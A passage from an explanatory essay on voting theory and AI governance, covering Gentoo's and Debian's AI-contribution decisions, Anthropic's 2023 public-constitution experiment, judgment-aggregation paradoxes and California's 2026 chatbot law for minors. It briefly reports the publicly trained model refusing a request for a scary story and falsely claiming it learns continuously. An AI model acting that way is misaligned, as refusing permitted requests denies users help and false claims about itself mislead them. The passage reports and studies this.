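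The council chose between a single text and no policy, while Debian's voters ranked eight texts and a default. Gentoo developers also raised other ideas. Freeman wanted to publicize the existing rules, and Jolly wanted guidelines. Oskari Pirhonen, who supported the ban, asked about contributors with weak English who used AI for documentation and disclosed it. Górny answered that helping them write from scratch would take less effort than untangling a chatbot's text. None of these ideas became a motion, so the unanimous vote shows only that six people preferred a ban to no policy. Most of them had already endorsed a ban by name, so guidelines would probably have lost anyway, but in a more divided council, leaving out the other options could have decided the result.

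Gentoo recorded its reasons more clearly than Debian did. Its policy page gives the copyright, quality and ethical arguments next to the rule, and anyone can look up how each member voted. Debian's ballot was secret, and although each proposal had its own arguments, nobody can tell which of them persuaded the 425 voters. Still, Górny wrote Gentoo's page after the vote, and other supporters did not share all of his reasons. Zamarin, for example, blamed the layoffs mainly on an ordinary economic cycle.

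Gentoo's policy is also easier to revise in principle, because the council meets every month, whereas a new Debian resolution needs sponsors, a discussion period and another vote of the whole membership. But the revisit clause sets no date for a review, so supporters of AI have to make the case for change. Better models could resolve the concern about quality. A model trained only on Gentoo's own code might resolve the one about copyright, and even Schwartz accepted that such a model would not infringe any. However, the ethical objections are largely about how AI companies behave, which better output would not change. More than two years later the council had not altered the ban, while Debian's winning text allows the project's position to evolve without a new resolution.

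Different people made the two decisions, 28 months apart, so these cases don't establish that panels restrict AI and referendums permit it. Zamarin's experiment failed with the models of early 2024, and coding tools had improved greatly by the time Debian voted. The memberships also seem to have differed from the start, because Debian's contributors discussed a ban in 2024, with the same tools available, and did not adopt one. The decisions were not independent either, since Arian Ott cited Gentoo's ban as an example when Debian discussed Nussbaum's draft in February 2026.

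Borisov's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code* reports that the steering committee of GCC, a widely used set of compilers, also restricted AI-generated code. The policy rejects substantial code derived from AI output but lets contributors use AI to explore ideas or understand existing code. This is another restriction adopted by a panel, but the panel may not be the reason for it, since compiler developers may simply worry more about copyright than Debian's volunteers do.

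A 2024 Gentoo referendum might well have produced the same ban, since 17 of the 19 participants in the mailing-list thread supported it. But people who write to a mailing list are not a random sample. Cohensius, Manor and colleagues (2016) point out in *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* that a small group of dedicated voters decides many online polls, and that the results may not represent everyone else.

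### The referendum paradox

A panel can also depart from public opinion even when everyone votes and every representative follows their district's majority. Suppose nine people are deciding whether to adopt the norm "disclose AI assistance". They are split into three districts of three, and each district elects one representative.

| District | Voters for the norm | Voters against | Representative's vote |
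|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 0 | 3 | No |
| Total | 4 | 5 | Adopted, 2 to 1 |

The panel adopts the norm although a referendum would have rejected it by 5 to 4. Scholars call this the referendum paradox. It happens because the narrow majorities in A and B each count as much as the unanimous opposition in C.

How often the panel and the public disagree depends on how opinion is spread. If each of the nine voters decides by tossing a coin, the panel and the public disagree in 54 of the 512 equally likely vote patterns, or about 10.5%. The figure rises to about 16% with three very large districts and to about 21% with a great many large districts. These figures assume that the public is always almost evenly divided, so they overstate the risk where one side has a clear lead everywhere.

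Gaps can be much larger when opinion clusters by district. If there are 101 districts of 101 voters each, and a norm wins 51 districts by 51 votes to 50 but has no supporters in the other 50, the panel adopts it with the support of only 25.5% of voters. The 2016 US presidential election is a familiar example of a similar paradox, though states differ in size and there were other candidates. Donald Trump won the Electoral College with 46.1% of the popular vote to Hillary Clinton's 48.2%, according to *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy* (Magdon-Ismail and Xia, 2018).

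Gentoo avoids this form of the problem because all its developers elect the whole council. The council could still have misjudged their views, since they had elected it before Górny raised the question, but they could respond at the annual elections. According to the roll call of the Gentoo Council (2026), five of the seven members from April 2024 were still serving in February 2026. Johnson, who had opposed an outright ban, had also gained a seat. These results are at best weak evidence of what developers think about AI, because the council deals with many other matters too.

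### The Condorcet jury theorem

A panel that departs from public opinion might be defended on the ground that its members know more. Condorcet, who described the voting cycle, also proposed a way to think about this in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. It assumes an odd number of voters, *n*, each of whom has the same chance *p* of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if more than half of them are, and the chance of that is the sum of

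C(*n*, *k*) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*. Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the chance falls toward zero. At exactly one half, extra voters make no difference.

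If three voters are each right 55% of the time, the formula gives a 57% chance that the majority is right. The next table applies the formula to a panel of seven, to 425 people (the turnout in Debian's vote) and to 1,001 people.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 7 | Majority of 425 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 39% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 55% of the time | 61% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
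| 70% of the time | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A large electorate therefore magnifies whatever tendency its members have. Seven experts who are each right 70% of the time do worse than 425 ordinary voters who are each right 55% of the time. Each expert would have to be right about 83% of the time to match them. But if the public is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, perhaps because of a widespread misconception, even a mediocre panel is much safer.

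The theorem favors a large electorate only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, and this assumption of independence is hard to meet. If all seven council members trusted the same expert, they would be right as often as that expert. In Gentoo's thread, members announced their views within hours of reading the same email, and many replies amounted to "+1". Debian's voters had also read the same arguments, so treating their votes as 425 separate judgments would exaggerate their reliability.

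The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Some of Gentoo's questions were of this kind. Developers could check whether AI-assisted ebuilds contain more errors than others, and courts may eventually settle whether the output infringes copyright. But two developers who agree about the error rate and the energy use can still disagree about whether Gentoo should take a stand against AI companies. If 55% of members want it to, a vote of 1,001 of them will almost certainly reveal that majority, but the size of the vote is no evidence that the other 45% are wrong. Someone who believes that moral questions have correct answers could apply the theorem to them, but would first need a reason to think that most voters are more often right than wrong.

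For differences of value, a better test is how close the decision comes to what the whole population wants. Cohensius and colleagues apply this test to proxy voting, in which people who don't vote pass their votes to the active voter whose views are nearest to their own. Suppose opinions on AI tools are spread evenly from 0 (ban them) to 10 (allow them freely), with a median of 5. Only three people vote, at 1, 2 and 6, and the group adopts the median of the votes cast. With one vote each, the result is 2. If everyone else chooses the nearest of the three as a proxy, the voter at 6 represents everyone above 4 and holds 60% of the votes. The result is then 6, which is 1 point from the population's median instead of 3.

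They prove that when a group takes the median on a single scale like this, proxies never move the result further from what the population wants. When the group votes on many separate yes-or-no issues, proxies help mainly if the active voters are few or disagree strongly. An elected panel would work similarly if its members' votes were weighted by their support, but each member of Gentoo's council has one vote regardless of how many developers supported them.

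### How large a panel should be

For questions of fact, the jury theorem suggests a trade-off between a smaller panel, whose members can be better informed, and a larger one, which can correct more individual mistakes. Magdon-Ismail and Xia model this by dividing the electorate into groups that each elect one representative. A majority of the representatives then decides a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. The model draws each person's competence, meaning their chance of being right, at random from the same distribution.

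In one of their examples, people's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 99%. The average is 49.5%, so a very large referendum is almost certain to get the answer wrong. If people form groups of five and each group sends the member most likely to be right, the representatives are right 82.5% of the time on average. With 35 people, a direct vote would be right about 48% of the time, while a panel of seven chosen this way would be right about 98% of the time.

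Magdon-Ismail and Xia find that when the cost of voting is fixed, the best size for a group electing one representative stays below a constant, however large the electorate. The number of representatives should therefore grow in proportion to the population. If competence is spread evenly from 0 to 100% and each group picks its best member, groups of about six do best in a large electorate. Larger groups contain better candidates, but going from six people to twelve raises a representative's average accuracy only from 86% to 92% and halves the number of representatives. With groups of six, an electorate of 1,045, the size of Debian's, would need about 174 representatives.

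Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021), in *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*, reach a similar result from a different starting point. They assume that the panel consists of the best experts in the population, so adding seats lowers its members' average expertise. The best size is still proportional to the population, even if the top experts are almost always right. They find that real congresses are far smaller than this, and work out when a congress below the best size would still outperform a direct vote.

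Neither result shows that seven seats are too few for Gentoo. Under the same generous assumptions, 1,045 people in seven groups would elect representatives who are right more than 99% of the time, and the panel would make a mistake less than once in ten million decisions. A panel of 174 would do better still, but the difference would be too small to notice. The best size also depends on costs. If the cost of voting rises as a power of the number of representatives, and the benefit of a correct decision rises as a power of the population, Magdon-Ismail and Xia find that the best panel grows at most with the logarithm of the population. Each doubling of the electorate then adds roughly the same small number of seats. If there is a limit to how competent representatives can be, the best number of seats eventually stops growing.

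The quality of the panel depends more on whether voters can recognize competent candidates, which is harder when one panel decides many questions. Gentoo's council, for example, approved $10,800 for storage hardware at the same meeting where it first discussed AI. Magdon-Ismail and Xia warn that if groups choose representatives for their competence on a single favorite issue, decisions on the others can be disastrous. They propose that each group instead elect the member with the highest total competence across all issues. They show that if the issues are independent, and under further assumptions about competence, a large enough panel elected this way will almost certainly decide every issue correctly.

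## Anthropic's 2023 public constitution and voting on each principle separately

Magdon-Ismail and Xia's last result holds only if the issues before the panel are independent. Principles for an AI model usually aren't, since a rule about privacy can conflict with a rule about preventing harm. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that tests ways for the public to steer technology, had about 1,000 American adults vote on such principles one at a time, then trained a model on the result.

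A sampled panel voted and researchers decided what to do with the votes, so this was neither a referendum nor an elected panel. But voting on each principle separately works the same way as any ballot that splits a policy into separate questions, or a council that votes on a text clause by clause.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The 1,002 participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that they supplied 21 statements to start and let participants add more only after casting 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They considered "The AI should report illegal activity"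 irrelevant, for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything.

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the rate of agreement in one group by the rate in the other. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.665. A statement that one group firmly rejects scores close to zero however popular it is with the other, so a large group cannot simply outvote a small one. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

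The researchers took statements from the top of this list until they had 95 distinct ideas, because they had counted 95 in Anthropic's own constitution for Claude. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the statement in the example would have failed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other cut-offs were possible. They wanted the two constitutions to be of similar length, partly so the training would work and partly so they could compare the models.

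Three people then merged similar statements and settled their disagreements by consensus. For instance, they combined a statement that AI should be easy to understand with another that its answers should be clear and concise. They also rewrote the statements as instructions for training, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution had 75 principles. Participants did not vote on the merged wording or on the document as a whole.

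### How the trained model compared

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, has a model compare two responses and choose the one that better fits a written principle. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two texts shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

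The two models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model. On a test of whether answers rely on stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and religion. Its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every American political group than the standard model's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often.

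Human raters found the models equally helpful but scored the standard model 22 Elo points higher for harmlessness. That gap corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, and Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant. In their table, the same scores are labelled "harmfulness", which would reverse the meaning. Anthropic's policy summary, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), omits the difference and describes the models as "equally helpful and harmless".

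Anthropic called the project an experiment and said that future versions could change who takes part, how the constitution is put together and how researchers evaluate the model. According to Landemore, the public had no comparable role in writing Claude's current constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project claims in *Alignment Assemblies*, a page about its 2023 pilots, that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI showed that democracy can do a good job of deciding how to govern AI. The Anthropic experiment shows that a company can turn public votes into a working model, but it does not settle whether the votes produced a coherent set of norms.

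### Whether the principles fit together

Huang and colleagues checked the principles for duplicates, irrelevant statements and a lack of consensus, but not for conflicts. They say they included principles "independently of each other" and left any trade-offs to the model. They write that choosing those trade-offs "will need much more human input and care".

Some principles clearly conflict. One favors the response that least invades privacy, and another favors the response least likely to let someone come to harm through inaction. If a parent who fears that a child is suicidal asked how to read the child's messages, the two principles would favor different answers. Under another pair, the model should not help with unlawful acts but should go along with questions "without filter".

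The trained model's behavior also suggests that it had to resolve conflicts between principles that participants never considered. The constitution favored responses that were creative, helpful and "least scary". When asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one and the public model refused. Participants who agreed that a chatbot shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of threats rather than ghost stories. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model said it was learning continuously. That answer fits a principle about learning from mistakes but not the one about being as truthful as possible, since a model of this kind doesn't change as people talk to it.

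In this experiment, training determined how the model balanced conflicting principles, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed the principles at all. One could defend leaving such conflicts open by pointing to legal systems, where judges weigh competing principles case by case. But judges explain how they weighed the principles, and other courts can overrule them.

Two openly contradictory statements were left out of the public constitution, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were excluded because the opinion groups did not agree on them, not because they contradicted each other. The constitution has no rule about whether the individual or the common good should come first.

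### The discursive dilemma

Conflicts can arise even when every voter's own views are perfectly consistent. Suppose that a chatbot can alert parents, and that a community votes separately on three statements:

- *p*: The chatbot should tell a parent when a minor is at serious risk.
- *q*: Heavy nightly use of the chatbot is a serious risk.
- *r*: The chatbot should tell a parent about heavy nightly use.

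Everyone accepts that *r* holds exactly if *p* and *q* both do. The community consists of three blocs of equal size.

| | *p* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Bloc 2 would alert parents to serious risks but doesn't think late-night chatting is one. Bloc 3 thinks it is, but wants teenagers to be able to talk in confidence. Both positions are consistent, but the majority's is not, because it requires the chatbot to report serious risks, counts late-night chatting as one, and forbids reporting it. Two thirds of voters accept *p* and two thirds accept *q*, but only one third accept both.

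Scholars call this the discursive dilemma. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to it in 1986 in the law of contracts and courts, and *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to 1952 and 1922. In the standard example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires a valid contract and a breach of it. One judge finds both, one finds only a valid contract and one finds only a breach. A majority accepts each condition, but two of the three judges find the defendant not liable. The modern literature therefore first presented the dilemma as a problem for small panels of experts rather than mass electorates.

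### List and Pettit's theorem

Majority rule is not the only procedure with this defect. In 2002 the political theorists Christian List and Philip Pettit asked whether any other way of combining yes-or-no judgments could avoid it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, consider a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate claims, such as *p* and *q*, together with the combined claim "*p* and *q*" and its negation. They set three conditions for the procedure:

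- Universal domain: it accepts every possible combination of individual views, as long as each person's own views are complete and logically consistent.
- Anonymity: as in May's theorem, it doesn't matter who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's decision on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

They also want the group's judgments to be as rational as those of its members. For each statement, the group must accept either the statement or its negation (completeness), but never both (consistency). It must also accept whatever follows from the statements it accepts (deductive closure). According to the theorem, no procedure meets all of these requirements.

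The proof needs only the three blocs from the example, treated as three people. Two of them accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept the negation of "*p* and *q*". Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "*p* and *q*", which implies *p*, but the group has not accepted *p*.

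The same argument works for larger odd-sized groups. If each extra person who accepts both claims is matched by one who rejects both, the three statements still have equal support. In an even-sized group, half can accept "*p* and *q*" while the other half reject it. The procedure must treat the two halves alike, so it accepts either both the statement and its negation or neither.

List and Pettit's theorem resembles Arrow's, which Debian's vote illustrated, but neither is a special case of the other. Franz Dietrich and List later connected them. According to *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026), they showed that in a broad class of logics, including one that covers Arrow's rankings, any procedure that decides each question independently and meets some technical conditions is dictatorial. A group that still decides each question in isolation therefore can't avoid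 dictatorship just by giving up systematicity and treating some questions differently from others.

*Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) cites a result by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe that identifies when majority voting cannot produce a contradiction. This holds if every contradiction among the statements comes down to a clash between two of them. If two statements each have a majority, at least one voter must have accepted both, and a consistent voter would not accept a contradictory pair. With three statements, as in the example, each can have a majority without any voter accepting all three. The result applies to judgments about what the rules should be, not to votes like Debian's, in which a voter could consistently prefer each of two incompatible policies to having none.

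A community can also avoid contradictions by requiring more than a simple majority. List and Pettit report that when people vote on *k* statements, the adopted ones are always consistent if each needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. With three statements, each would need more than two thirds, so none of the majorities in the example would qualify. With 75 principles, each would need more than 98.7%.

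Anthropic's cut-off gave weaker protection of the same kind. At a score of 0.723, the two groups' rates of agreement averaged at least 85%, since the average for a given score is lowest when both rates are equal, and 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.723. Averaged across the two groups, at most 15% therefore withheld agreement from any statement that passed. If a set of statements is contradictory, every consistent voter must withhold agreement from at least one of them, so these shares must add up to at least 100%, which takes at least seven statements. If everyone had voted on every statement, no contradictory set of six or fewer could therefore have passed.

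The average participant cast 38 votes, about one for every seven of the 275 statements, so different people judged different parts of the constitution. The principles in the public constitution can also conflict even when each has high agreement. People can all want a chatbot to respect privacy and prevent harm but disagree about which matters more in a given case. Huang and colleagues recognize that people may support the same general principle but disagree about how to apply it.

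Requiring more agreement also leaves more questions unanswered. List and Pettit warn that a group that can act only when nearly everyone agrees will often be unable to act. An AI model still has to respond to users, so its developer or its training determines how it handles the questions the public left open.

### The multiple-election paradox

Separate votes can also produce a logically consistent package that nobody wanted. If three voters each want exactly one of three safeguards for minors, and each wants a different one, majority votes on each safeguard would reject all three, even though every voter wanted one.

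| | Nightly time limit | Alert to a parent | Warning screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Voter 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Result | No, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Every safeguard fails, so minors get none, although all three voters wanted them to have one. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) studied this kind of result in *The paradox of multiple elections*. They call a result a paradox when the combination that wins question by question receives the fewest votes as a combination, or ties for the fewest.

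How bad this is depends on whether the voters' preferences are separable, meaning that a voter's opinion of one safeguard does not depend on what happens to the others. If Voter 1 thinks that time limits work and the other two measures are useless, the result gives her what she wants on two questions out of three. But if all three voters think that one safeguard is enough and that having none would be worst, separate votes have given everyone their worst outcome.

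*How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?* examines another problem that voters with nonseparable preferences face when they fill in the ballot. Voter 1 might support the parental alert if she knew that the time limit would fail, but she has to vote on both at once and can't make her vote on one depend on the result of the other.

In a manuscript version of their work, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker show that voting on each question separately selects the package with the most points when a package gains one point for every question on which it matches a voter's ballot and loses one for every mismatch. Having no safeguards matches each ballot in the table on two questions out of three, so it earns one point per voter, or three in total. The time limit alone earns three points from voter 1 but loses one point from each of the other two, for a total of one. Separate votes therefore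 treat "no safeguards" as a good compromise between the three voters, even if all of them consider it a disaster.

Brams and colleagues also looked at real ballots. In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 propositions, and none of the 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County was on the winning side of all 28. There are more than 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, and 1.8 million voters could have chosen fewer than 1% of them, which makes the result less surprising. It also does no harm if the propositions are unrelated, because a voter who loses on one subject can still be content with the result on another.

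Their other cases are more telling because they involve fewer choices. In the 1980 federal elections, voters chose a Republican president, a Republican Senate and a Democratic House, but this was only the fourth most popular of the eight possible combinations. In 1993 the House of Representatives passed both a budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, but only 18% of its members supported both. The House is an elected panel, and its members knew far more about the two bills than most voters know about a ballot proposition. The figure shows how weak support for a combination can be even in a legislature, but it doesn't prove that the House made a mistake, because some members may have been happy to win on one bill and lose on the other.

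Condorcet cycles are a special case of the same paradox. Suppose a group ranks a ban on AI tools, a disclosure rule and free use by voting on three questions: whether a ban is better than disclosure, whether disclosure is better than free use, and whether free use is better than a ban. A person with a consistent ranking can answer yes to at most two of them. In a cycle, each question gets a majority of yes votes, so the group answers yes to all three, which none of its members could have done. Brams and colleagues discuss two apparent cycles in the House of Representatives, over the Wilmot Proviso of 1846 and the Revenue Act of 1932.

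### What a panel can do about conflicts

List and Pettit's theorem, like Arrow's, applies to a small council as much as to a whole electorate. A panel's advantage is that its members can see the results together, notice a conflict and vote again under a different procedure, though each procedure they might use has a drawback.

If the panel votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, the result is consistent. In the example with parents and nightly use, *p* and *q* both pass, so the chatbot must tell parents about nightly use although two thirds of the members oppose it. In a more extreme case from List and Pettit, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay raise to fund a safety device. They have agreed to do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so each premise passes by 2 to 1,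 and the employees must give up the raise although all three oppose doing so.

Members can also disagree about which statements are the premises. Suppose the panel votes on any two of the three statements and works out the third logically from those results.

| Statements put to a vote | Results | What follows | Majority overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* and *q* | Yes, yes | Tell parents about nightly use | Two thirds against *r* |
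| *p* and *r* | Yes, no | Nightly use is not a serious risk | Two thirds for *q* |
| *q* and *r* | Yes, no | No general duty to tell parents about serious risks | Two thirds for *p* |

Whoever sets the order can therefore choose any of three outcomes. The order can also determine the outcome by accident when a body makes decisions over several months. List and Pettit imagine a party that promises lower taxes in January and higher defense spending in June, and has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. By then, its earlier votes leave it little choice, whatever most members think.

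There is a good argument here for voting on *p* and *q*. Under the second row, the panel would conclude that nightly use is harmless because its members don't want to tell parents about it, which is a poor way to settle a question that evidence can help answer. The panel could ask researchers about *q* and keep *p*, a question of values, for itself. But the members of bloc 2 would then have a reason to vote tactically. They support *p* but oppose *r*, and voting against *p* would block the alert, though it would also defeat the general rule.

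A panel can instead vote on whole packages. For the three safeguards there are eight, from none to all of them. Suppose all three voters think that one safeguard is best and none is worst, and rank the single safeguards as follows:

- Voter 1: time limit, alert, warning screen
- Voter 2: alert, warning screen, time limit
- Voter 3: warning screen, time limit, alert

Any single safeguard now beats having none by 3 to 0, so package voting prevents the worst outcome, a package that nobody wants. But it creates a cycle in which the time limit beats the alert, the alert beats the warning screen and the warning screen beats the time limit, each by 2 to 1.

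Voting on the safeguards one at a time doesn't remove the difficulty either, because the result depends on the order of the votes and on how far ahead the members think. Suppose the panel votes on the time limit, then the alert, then the warning screen, and stops once it has adopted one. If members vote yes only for their favorite among the safeguards still available, the time limit fails. Voter 1 then joins voter 2 in supporting the alert, which passes. But voter 3 likes the alert least. If she expects the alert to pass, she will vote for the time limit in the first round, and it will win instead.

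Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters choose among packages by approval voting, where they mark every package they find acceptable, or by the Borda count, which gives points by rank. Neither method can produce a cycle. In this example, assuming that voters approve any single safeguard, both methods would leave the three single safeguards tied and well ahead of having none. A panel could break the tie by drawing lots. But under the Borda count, as under Debian's method, adding or removing a losing package can change the winner.

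An electorate can also use these methods, as Debian's developers did when they voted on complete texts. But the 75 principles of the public constitution could form nearly 40 billion trillion combinations, so somebody would have to select a few for the ballot. A panel faces the same number of combinations, but it can discuss the clauses that conflict and rewrite them. For example, it might limit *p* to immediate physical danger, which would leave nightly use outside the rule and might satisfy blocs 2 and 3. The public would then have a consistent norm that it had never voted on, so some designers add a ratification.

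A panel could also let its chair settle contradictions. List and Pettit compare this to the authority of company directors, whose decisions shareholders can still reverse. This method is quick and always gives a consistent result, but it violates anonymity because one member's opinion counts for more than the others'. Anthropic's experiment worked similarly but allowed no appeal, since the researchers chose the cut-off and the trained model dealt with the conflicts.

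### Whether deliberation prevents the problem

Discussion might make special procedures unnecessary, even without bringing people to agreement, if it led them to disagree along a single dimension. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that majority views are consistent if people can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question. Because that person's views are consistent, the majority's are too.

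No such order exists for the three blocs in the parental-alert example. Whichever bloc stands in the middle, it disagrees with both of its neighbors on one question. But if bloc 2 persuades bloc 3 that heavy nightly use is not a serious risk, the blocs line up by how willing they are to involve parents, with bloc 2 in the middle. The majority then accepts *p* and rejects *q* and *r*. This is bloc 2's position, and it is coherent even though the blocs still disagree about *p*.

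It is less clear how often real discussions have this effect. List and Pettit mention deliberation as a possible route to convergence, but they also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work on group polarization suggests that discussion can push people toward more extreme positions. In their pay-raise example, the employees reach a contradictory result even after deliberating. Discussion can also reveal new considerations, and people who had argued only about privacy may find that they also disagree about safety and cost.

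The cases so far provide little evidence either way. Debian's vote produced no cycle after weeks of argument, but nobody had recorded the developers' rankings beforehand. Participants in Anthropic's experiment could read and vote on one another's statements but could not discuss them, and they still agreed on most. Huang and colleagues measured how evenly each statement divided the voters, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for an even split, and found a median of 0.25. So people can agree widely on general principles without deliberating. Discussion might be more useful for specific cases in which those principles conflict. Huang and colleagues suggest both deliberation and judgments about particular cases for future work.

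### Social choice in AI training since then

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* criticizes the 2023 method because it "provides no formal guarantees" and does not use established results from social choice theory. The paper proposes treating the choice of a constitution as multi-winner voting, in which voters elect a group of winners, such as a committee. The candidates are principles, and the winning set is the constitution. Researchers have studied many multi-winner rules, including some that guarantee each group of voters a share of the winners in proportion to its size.

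Proportional rules could serve minorities better than the 2023 method, which discarded any principle that one of the two groups disliked, but they could also make the constitution less coherent. If 60% of voters put individual liberty first and 40% put collective welfare first, a proportional rule might select principles from both sides, including the contradictory pair that Anthropic's cut-off excluded. A committee can contain members who disagree because they will go on to debate and vote. Principles in a constitution don't go through that later step, so the voting rule would also need to require that the winning principles be compatible.

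The paper also applies social choice to decisions before and after this stage. The public could help decide whether a developer should build a system at all, what kinds of data to train it on and how well it must perform before release. For a numerical standard, such as the highest acceptable level of bias, the paper suggests taking the median of people's answers, which limits the influence of extreme ones. A multi-winner vote could select the qualities to measure. But choosing the qualities and setting the standards depend on each other, since someone might accept a loose standard for bias only if there is a strict one for accuracy. Separate votes on safeguards raise the same difficulty. The paper describes making the two decisions together as an open problem, with no known existing work on it.

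There is no time to vote on each conversation once a model is in use, so under the paper's approach the public would set abstract principles in advance. The paper lists how to handle conflicts between those principles among the decisions that remain. It also proposes a test of the results, in which testers could compare a model's response with the one it would have given without public input, and count how often everyone consulted prefers the response without it. This would detect cases like the three safeguards, in which separate votes lead to an outcome that all the voters consider worse than an available alternative, and nobody would have to find the conflict in the text first. The paper reports no trials of the test, which would require people to state their preferences in enough detail for testers to compare the responses.

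## California's chatbot rules, from ballot initiative to legislature

In 2026 California adopted detailed rules on how chatbots must treat children. The state legislature, an elected panel of 120 members, passed them after OpenAI and a child-advocacy group had tried to put rules to a direct vote, first with rival initiatives and then with a joint one. Californians never voted on the question, but the rival drafts, the bill and the arguments over them still allow a close comparison of ballot initiatives and legislation.

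### From a veto to Adam's Law

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one chatbot bill, state senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, and vetoed another, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users, tell anyone they know to be a minor that the chatbot is AI, and remind minors every three hours to take a break. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots might foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, among other things. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) quotes Newsom's objection that AB 1064 could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use. He promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026.

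Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that had sponsored AB 1064, blamed industry lobbying for the veto. In the group's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), chief executive James Steyer said he planned to bring back a stronger bill in 2026. Nine days later he also filed a ballot initiative, the California Kids AI Safety Act. The initiative reused much of the vetoed bill's language and went further, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*.

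OpenAI responded on December 5 with its own initiative, filed by a Sacramento lawyer. The *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025) would have added little to what SB 243 already required. On January 9, 2026, the two sides announced that they had merged their efforts. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, 2026) was formally an amendment to OpenAI's initiative, although Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author. Steyer said he didn't want to confuse voters with competing measures and would pursue "every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot".

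In a letter to legislators on February 4, eight advocates for child safety and technology accountability argued that the ballot measure would shield AI companies from existing consumer law and be hard to change later (Bennett, Haworth et al., 2026). On February 10, the state cleared the campaign to collect signatures, but the sponsors later put it on hold. By July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that supporters and opponents of a new bill, SB 1119, appeared to agree that the legislature was a far better place to settle the matter.

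Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119 and named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT coached him. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it on September 10.

### Four versions of the rules

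The table compares the main provisions. It draws on the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025) for Common Sense Media's initiative, and on Padilla's office and the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) for the statute.

| | Common Sense Media's initiative | OpenAI's initiative | Merged initiative | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Ban AI products that pose an "unacceptable risk" to minors | Repeat the duties in SB 243 | Require safeguards against "severe harm" | Require safeguards, with liability for failing to take reasonable measures against listed harmful outputs |
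| Children's data | No sale without the child's consent, or a parent's for those under 13 | No rule | No sale without a parent's consent, with exceptions | Privacy rules stricter than existing law |
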